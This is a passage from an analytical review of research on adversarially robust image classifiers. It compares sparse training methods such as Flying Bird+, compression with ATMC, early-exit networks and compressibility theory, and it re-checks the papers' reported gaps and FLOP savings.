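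| Network | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Gap (points) | Training FLOPs, relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.10% | 43.61% | 38.82 | 100% |
| Small dense | 49.04% | 44.18% | 21.68 | 9% |
| Random pruning | 49.32% | 43.97% | 25.70 | 20% |
| Random pruning, planned by layer | 51.12% | 46.74% | 25.41 | 31% |
| Robust Bird | 50.18% | 46.10% | 23.37 | 27% |
| Flying Bird | 51.62% | 46.37% | 28.90 | 31% |
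| Flying Bird+ | 51.70% | 47.51% | 23.89 | 16% |

At the end of training, Flying Bird+ was 3.90 points ahead of the dense network in robust accuracy and within half a point of it in standard accuracy, while using 84% fewer training FLOPs. With early stopping, its lead in robust accuracy was only 0.60 points. The tables have no error bars, and changing how often Flying Bird+ updated its mask moved its best robust accuracy by up to 1.1 points.

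At their best, the small dense network and plain random pruning were about two points worse than the dense network. *Sparsity Winning Twice* takes this as evidence that the pattern of connections matters, not only the number of weights. But the result for planned random pruning suggests that much of the benefit comes simply from how many weights each layer keeps. This method sets those numbers with a formula, then picks the weights at random. It matched the dense network and beat Robust Bird, which had searched for its mask.

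Planned random pruning is also the natural control for Flying Bird, which starts from the same kind of mask but rewires the connections during training. Rewiring raised the best result by half a point and lowered the final one by 0.37 points. At 90% sparsity, it raised the best result more, from 49.74% with the fixed random mask to 50.97%.

Higher sparsity reduced overfitting further, but eventually lowered the best robust accuracy the network reached. With Flying Bird+ at 95% sparsity, robust accuracy fell by only 0.53 points late in training, from 49.37% to 48.84%, but its best result was 1.73 points below that of the dense network.

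Flying Bird+ loses its small lead with early stopping under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. With the best weights, the dense network scored 47.41% and Flying Bird+ scored 47.06%. With the final weights, the dense network scored 41.59% and Flying Bird+ scored 44.09%. CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern, with 23.16% and 22.90% for the best weights and 17.68% and 20.31% for the final weights. Sparsity limits the damage from training for too long, but early stopping also prevents that damage in a dense network. Flying Bird+ is about as robust as a dense network stopped in time and needs far fewer operations.

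Results under PGD-20 on other datasets and networks also point to rough parity. With early stopping, Flying Bird+ was 0.48 points behind the dense ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. With VGG-16, it was 0.08 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 ahead on CIFAR-100.

### Why the gap narrows

The gap between training and test accuracy can shrink because test accuracy rises or because training accuracy falls. *Sparsity Winning Twice* doesn't say whether its reported gap uses the best or the final weights, but its results for a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, rule out the best weights. The dense version had a gap of 52.60 points and a best robust test accuracy of 54.73%, which would imply an impossible training accuracy of 107%. Adding the gap to the final test accuracy of 46.83% gives a possible 99.43%.

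Adding the gap to the final test accuracy gives the robust training accuracy of the two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10:

- **Dense:** 43.61 + 38.82 = 82.43%
- **Flying Bird+:** 47.51 + 23.89 = 71.40%

The gap between training and test accuracy narrowed by 14.93 points because test accuracy rose by 3.90 points and training accuracy fell by 11.03. About three quarters of the narrowing therefore came from a poorer fit to the training data. That share is larger for the 34.44-point reduction on CIFAR-100 that the abstract highlights, where training accuracy fell by 30.69 points and test accuracy rose by 3.75. For WideResNet-34-10 at 80% sparsity, the gap narrowed by 5.87 points, but final test accuracy didn't improve.

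Fitting the training images less closely does no harm in itself, since memorising them has no value, but it makes the gap a poor measure of success. The small dense network had a narrower gap than Flying Bird+, yet its best robustness was clearly lower.

Wang's group also suggests that sparsity helps through flatter regions of the loss, the same explanation they suggested for the success of fast adversarial pre-training. Moving from training images to test images shifts the loss surface slightly, and this does less harm in a wide, flat valley than in a narrow one. They think Flying Bird+ ends in flatter valleys and Robust Bird provides a flatter place to start.

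The evidence for this is a set of plots for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They show wider valleys for the sparse networks, but the paper gives no numerical measure of flatness, and the Robust Bird plot is for 30% sparsity, far below the 80% and 90% of the main experiments. The group also did not test whether flatness causes the smaller gap. The gap may instead be smaller because networks with fewer weights have less capacity to memorise altered images, which would also explain why the small dense network had a narrow gap.

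### Small networks trained from scratch

Ye, Xu and colleagues, including Sijia Liu, found in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) that training a small dense network to be robust can fail badly, although it is simpler than training a sparse one. They instead pruned a large network while training it adversarially. Their method keeps two copies of the weights. Adversarial training updates the first copy, the second is a pruned version of it, and a penalty on the difference pulls the two together. By the end of training, removing the unwanted weights changes little.

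They mostly pruned whole filters, the groups of weights that each detect one pattern, which left an ordinary small network. On handwritten digits, their smallest network had only 11.35% accuracy, both with and without an attack, when they trained it adversarially from scratch. A network of the same size, pruned from one eight times as wide, had 97.31% accuracy without an attack and 92.16% under the PGD attack.

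The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 with ResNets. At one-sixteenth of ResNet-18's width, robust accuracy under PGD was 34.40% from scratch and 38.01% with pruning from a half-width network. At half width, it was 47.28% from scratch and 48.00% with pruning from the full network. A network with one-sixteenth of the width has only about 1/256 of the weights, because each layer has fewer filters and each filter has fewer inputs. This cut is far more severe than 80% sparsity, which may be why the small dense network in the 2022 study lost only two points. Pruning during training also requires adversarially training the large network first, so Ye and colleagues saved computation when running the network but not when training it, while Flying Bird is meant to save computation in both.

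They also doubted that lottery tickets exist in adversarial training. On digits, they gave small networks starting weights from larger ones, and six of the seven networks in the two smallest sizes still failed. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, a separate group in Shanghai (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2020) blamed pruning every layer by the same proportion, which can leave small layers with too few weights. When they ranked weights across the whole network instead, a ResNet-18 ticket at 80% sparsity had 48.19% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD, against 49.40% for the dense network. The success of planned random pruning also suggests that how weights are divided between layers matters.

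Wang and colleagues then put the trained ticket's weights back into the dense network, reset the remaining weights to their original random values, and retrained the network. Robust accuracy rose to 50.30%. If that small gain is real, a network can benefit from a sparse phase of training without staying sparse.

Adversarial tickets also have some theoretical support. In *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) searched untrained networks for a mask that would make the sparse network's outputs change during adversarial training in nearly the same way as the dense network's. They proved that such subnetworks exist for fully connected networks with a squared-error loss, and reported experiments in which the sparse networks performed as well as dense ones trained adversarially. But a subnetwork that follows the dense one this closely would presumably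 overfit like it too, so the theorem is stronger support for training with less computation than for better generalization.

The evidence is more favourable to sparse training when robustness is measured on image corruptions, which aren't designed to fool the model. In *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024), a method that rewires the network's connections during training, with half the weights missing, beat dense training on 18 of 19 types of corruption. This result provides little evidence about robustness to deliberate attacks.

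### Fewer operations don't always save time

*Sparsity Winning Twice* reports in its abstract an 87.83% saving in training FLOPs for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, but that figure matches the paper's results for VGG-16. The ResNet-18 results give 86.94%. The paper also compares against a dense network trained for all 200 epochs. If the dense network peaks soon after epoch 100, as it did for Rice and colleagues, stopping there would halve its training FLOPs. A full run of Flying Bird+ on CIFAR-10 would then save about 69% instead of 84%, although stopping the sparse run early too would save more.

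These savings in arithmetic may not shorten training on an ordinary chip. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by anything else. To skip scattered zeros, a program has to store the position of every surviving weight and fetch the matching inputs from different places in memory, which can take longer than the multiplications it avoids. Flying Bird complicates this further by changing the positions about 35 times during training.

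Removing whole filters avoids the problem, because it leaves an ordinary small network. Wang's group left sparsity in channels and blocks to future work, but earlier results from Ye and colleagues suggest that this kind of sparsity would reduce robustness somewhat. They compared three ways of pruning VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Removing scattered weights preserved standard and robust accuracy best, and removing whole filters preserved them worst.

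## When does making a network cheaper cost it robustness?

At around 80% sparsity, a network such as Flying Bird+ can be about as robust as a dense one. Three years before Flying Bird+, Gui, Wang and colleagues tried much higher sparsity in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019), keeping as little as 0.1% of a network's weights. Their method, Adversarially Trained Model Compression (ATMC), combines pruning with two other ways of shrinking a network and imposes all three as constraints on the weights during adversarial training.

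### Compressing a network while training it

ATMC writes the weight matrix W of each layer as a product plus a correction, and limits the number of nonzero entries:

$$W = UV + C, \qquad \|U\|_0 + \|V\|_0 + \|C\|_0 \le k$$

Here ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries of a matrix, and k limits their total over all layers. If U and V contain only zeros, only C remains and the method reduces to ordinary pruning. The product UV can describe many weights with few numbers, and C corrects individual weights. In a layer with 100 rows and 100 columns, one full column of U and the matching row of V use 200 numbers to fill all 10,000 positions, although every row of the result is then a multiple of the same row.

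Another limit applies to quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. With b bits, each of the three matrices may contain at most 2ᵇ different nonzero values, or 256 for 8 bits. The values are learned during training and need not be evenly spaced.

Either limit is easy to enforce alone, but enforcing both at once is hard. ATMC therefore keeps a sparse copy and a quantized copy of the weights, much as Ye and colleagues kept two copies for pruning, and repeats four updates:

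1. Alter a batch of images with PGD.
2. Move the sparse copy down the loss on those images and towards the quantized copy, then keep only its k largest entries.
3. Add a running correction to the sparse copy and sort the resulting numbers into groups, one of them fixed at zero. Each group's average becomes a value in the quantized copy.
4. Add the remaining difference between the copies to the correction, so that a lasting disagreement pulls harder each time.

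Gui and colleagues first compared ATMC with ordinary pruning, which uses no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ordinary pruning gave the best standard accuracy but very poor robust accuracy, which they called the "hidden price" of compression. But the comparison doesn't show that pruning caused the poor robust accuracy, because ordinary training leaves even a dense network with almost no robust accuracy under PGD.

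The comparison with other adversarially trained networks is more informative. These are the robust accuracies of a ResNet-34, which has 21 million weights when dense, on CIFAR-10 under seven steps of PGD at 8/255:

| Method | 0.5% of weights kept | 0.3% kept | 0.1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune, then retrain adversarially | 45.69% | 42.47% | 33.98% |
| Prune during adversarial training | 48.13% | 45.59% | 35.32% |
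| ATMC, 32 bits | 48.75% | 46.45% | 36.08% |
| ATMC, 8 bits | 48.10% | 44.86% | 35.29% |

ATMC beat pruning followed by retraining by 3.06 points with 0.5% of the weights left and by 2.10 points with 0.1%. Most of this gain came from pruning and training at the same time, since the simpler method that also does this was never more than 0.86 points behind ATMC. The form UV + C made more difference in an extreme test on ResNet-101, with a bound of 4/255 and 0.08% of the weights left. ATMC had 43.47% robust accuracy in that test, compared with 40.24% for pruning during training and 32.54% for pruning followed by retraining.

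Compression this heavy does reduce robustness. When ATMC went from keeping 0.5% of the weights to keeping 0.1%, its robust accuracy fell by 12.67 points and its standard accuracy fell from 75.69% to 56.78%. Gui and colleagues concluded that robustness and accuracy inherently trade off at different compression ratios, though they said a properly compressed network can almost match the dense one. They tested with PGD, FGSM and one other attack, but not AutoAttack.

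### Spending less computation on easy images

A network can also use less computation without losing any weights, if it does less work on images that are easy to classify. *Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), another paper from Wang's group, added early exits to standard networks. These are small classifiers attached partway through the network. If an exit's prediction is confident enough, the network skips the remaining layers. The added classifiers increase the operation count by less than 2%.

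An attacker must choose which exits to target when a network has several, and Hu and colleagues defined three forms of attack. A single attack raises the loss at one exit. An average attack raises the average loss over all exits. A max-average attack prepares a single attack for each exit, then keeps whichever raises the average loss most. Their ResNet-38 had seven exits, which allowed seven single attacks, one average attack and one max-average attack. They reported the lowest of the nine robust accuracies.

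The network's robustness depended heavily on the attacks used in training. After training against attacks on the final exit alone, it had 42.74% robust accuracy when the attacker targeted that exit, but only 5.58% when the attacker targeted the second one. Training against max-average attacks raised the worst result to 43.32% under PGD-20, compared with 42.29% for the original ResNet-38, which was also adversarially trained. Standard accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.79% and 83.62%, and the network with exits used 27.2% fewer operations per image.

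The lead of 1.03 points is probably overstated. A real attacker could choose the most damaging of the nine attacks for each image, which would lower the score further, whereas the original network faced only one attack. Under FGSM, the original was slightly ahead, 51.11% to 51.05%. ATMC, applied to the same ResNet-38, reached 43.02% with slightly fewer operations, so the two methods are practically tied.

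The reduction in computation also shrank as the defence improved, from 63% with ordinary training to 39% with training against attacks on the final exit and 27% with training against max-average attacks. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that some images, altered or not, still need the full network. Early exits therefore lower average computation but not the capacity that robustness requires, and the device still has to store every weight. In *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* (2021), Hong, Kaya and colleagues showed that an attacker can also alter images so that they exit late, which removes much of the reduction in computation.

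### Scattered zeros and dominant neurons

Some kinds of compression may harm robustness even when training takes it into account. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) studied two properties that make a network easy to compress. Neuron compressibility means that a few neurons in each layer (rows of its weight matrix) account for most of the total weight magnitude, so the others can be removed. Spectral compressibility means that a few of a layer's singular values, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, are much larger than the rest, so a much simpler matrix can replace the original.

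For a layer with h rows and columns and k dominant singular values, they proved that

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

The left side is the largest singular value, which is the most the layer can stretch any change to its input. ‖W‖_F is the overall size of the weights, ε is the share of the singular values' total that lies outside the top k, and β measures how unequal the top k are. If the overall size is fixed, the limit rises as k falls.

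Barsbey and colleagues also derived a lower limit that behaves similarly, which matters because a higher upper limit alone doesn't prove that the layer stretches its input more. Suppose one layer has 100 singular values of 1 and another has four singular values of 5, with the rest zero. Both have an overall size of 10, because the squares of their singular values add up to 100. The first layer doesn't enlarge any change to its input, while the second multiplies a change by five if it points in one of four directions, which an attacker can aim for.

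Their second theorem combines the limits for all layers, with a correction for how well the sensitive directions of one layer line up with those of the next. This bounds how fast the network's internal representation can change, a rate similar to the one Guo and colleagues used to argue for sparsity. In a small digit classifier, the bound was about ten times too large, but its correlation with the measured gap between ordinary and adversarial loss was 0.947.

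The two theories seem to point in opposite directions, but the formula for neurons suggests how both can be right:

$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\varepsilon_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h k_r}+h\varepsilon_r}{k_\nu}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

Here k_ν is the number of dominant neurons and k_r is the number of dominant weights within each neuron. The limit rises when there are fewer dominant neurons and falls when each neuron has fewer dominant weights. Scattered zeros can therefore help robustness, while concentrating the dominant weights in a few neurons hurts it. Consistent with this, a penalty that pushed individual weights towards zero in an experiment could offset the harm from neuron compressibility, though not the harm from spectral compressibility.

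A network can lose much of its robustness while its standard accuracy barely changes. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin transformer on images of house numbers with an increasingly strong penalty that favoured a few dominant neurons. Standard accuracy fell from 88.9% to 87.5%, but robust accuracy under Auto-PGD attacks at 2/255 fell from 38.4% to 8.3%. They had not yet removed any neurons, so the damage came from making a few neurons dominant. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, where the same change fools a model on many images.

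Adversarial training raised robust accuracy overall, but the more compressible networks were still less robust. The same was true when a compressible network was frozen and used as the starting point for a new task.

These findings don't contradict Wang's main results, because his lottery tickets and the Bird methods mostly scatter their zeros. They also agree with Ye and colleagues' finding that removing whole filters preserved robustness worst. ATMC is less clear. Its product UV could concentrate the singular values, but nothing in the method forces it to, and Barsbey and colleagues cite it as an example of compression that benefits from adversarial training. Hardware gains most from removing whole neurons or filters, which these findings suggest is worse for robustness than scattered pruning.

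A compressible network may still be useful to anyone who plans to remove filters. When Barsbey and colleagues pruned two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, the compressible one never matched the other's original robust accuracy, but it held up considerably better under heavy pruning. They improved the results further by choosing what share of filters to remove from each layer based on how concentrated the layer was, and by training the largest filters to be more equal in size. Two existing methods for robust pruning also kept the layers' maximum stretch lower than ordinary pruning did, although neither was designed to.

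### The most robust networks are large

The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is a dense network with 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). MeanSparse, another entry, suppresses small variations in the same network's internal signals. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only AutoAttack, so it ranks MeanSparse first. None of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in that survey is newer than 2024, so the record seems to have stood for about two years.

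The record network has 94 layers and an estimated 365 million weights, 17 times as many as the ResNet-34 that ATMC compressed. The estimate is extrapolated from the counts Bartoldson and colleagues give for two smaller versions, 316 million weights at 82 layers and 267 million at 70. The record network's standard accuracy is 93.68%, while the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's survey reaches 99.50%.

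Still, size explains only part of the progress. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated images and fitted the loss with a formula. For perfect synthetic images it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, E is the loss that remains however large both become, and the other letters are fitted constants. More images can make up for fewer weights, and the formula implied that an earlier record holder was too large for its training budget. With the same budget, a network of 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a point more than the earlier network of 267 million. Halving a network from its most efficient size would need only about 10% more training computation for the same predicted loss.

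Small networks also benefit from extra data. A PreActResNet-18, a close relative of the ResNet-18 in the Flying Bird experiments, reached 58.50% robust accuracy on RobustBench after training on 100 million synthetic images. That is about 11 points more than either the dense ResNet-18 or Flying Bird+ reached under AutoAttack, so data and training recipe made far more difference than sparsity.

The leaderboard provides little evidence about pruning itself because it labels only two entries as compressed. The better one, a pruned WideResNet-28-10 from 2020, has 57.14% robust accuracy. The best dense network with that architecture reaches 67.73%, but it dates from 2024 and used 20 million synthetic images, so the gap doesn't measure how much robustness is lost to pruning. RobustBench also provides the missing AutoAttack result for Chen and colleagues' three-network average from 2020, which is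 51.56%, about three points lower than under PGD-20.

Larger models alone will not solve the problem. The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would do no better, because some attacks change an image so much that it no longer shows its original class. They judged 727 of the 2,629 images that fooled their best network to be invalid for this reason. The estimate relies on judgments from only three people, all from the research team, and GPT-4.

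*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also found that size helped across a range of larger image models. Each tenfold increase in weights lowered the attacks' average success rate by about 13 points. But the attacks were random changes, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than PGD, so the result is poor evidence about robustness to adversarial examples.

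### Fewer bits instead of fewer weights

Quantization seems to save space with less loss of robustness than removing more weights. In the ATMC experiments at 8/255, going from 32 bits to 8 cut the space for each weight's value to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by 0.65 to 1.59 points. The 8-bit network that kept 0.5% of its weights had 48.10% robust accuracy. The 32-bit network that kept 0.3% had 46.45%, even though its values took more than twice as much space.

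Gui and colleagues left the positions of the surviving weights out of their size measure, which makes the 8-bit networks look smaller than they are. If one weight in 200 survives at random, recording its position takes about nine bits, more than the value itself. Robustness also depends on when the weights are quantized. On images of house numbers, with 0.1% of the weights left, choosing the 8-bit values during training gave 40.28% robust accuracy, compared with 35.33% for rounding to evenly spaced values afterwards.

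Barsbey and colleagues suggest combining moderate pruning with quantization or with distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. But their theory doesn't yet cover quantization.

Quantization also did better than pruning in language models. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), by Hong, Duan and colleagues, including Wang, applied five compression methods to three models and scored them on eight aspects of trustworthiness. One was adversarial robustness, tested with changes to wording instead of pixel values. Models quantized to 4 bits stayed about as trustworthy as the originals, while pruning clearly reduced trustworthiness at only 50% sparsity. Quantizing to 3 bits also reduced it. These findings combine all eight aspects, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial robustness. The models date from 2023, and the pruning methods did not include adversarial training,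 which ATMC relied on to keep its sparse image classifiers robust.
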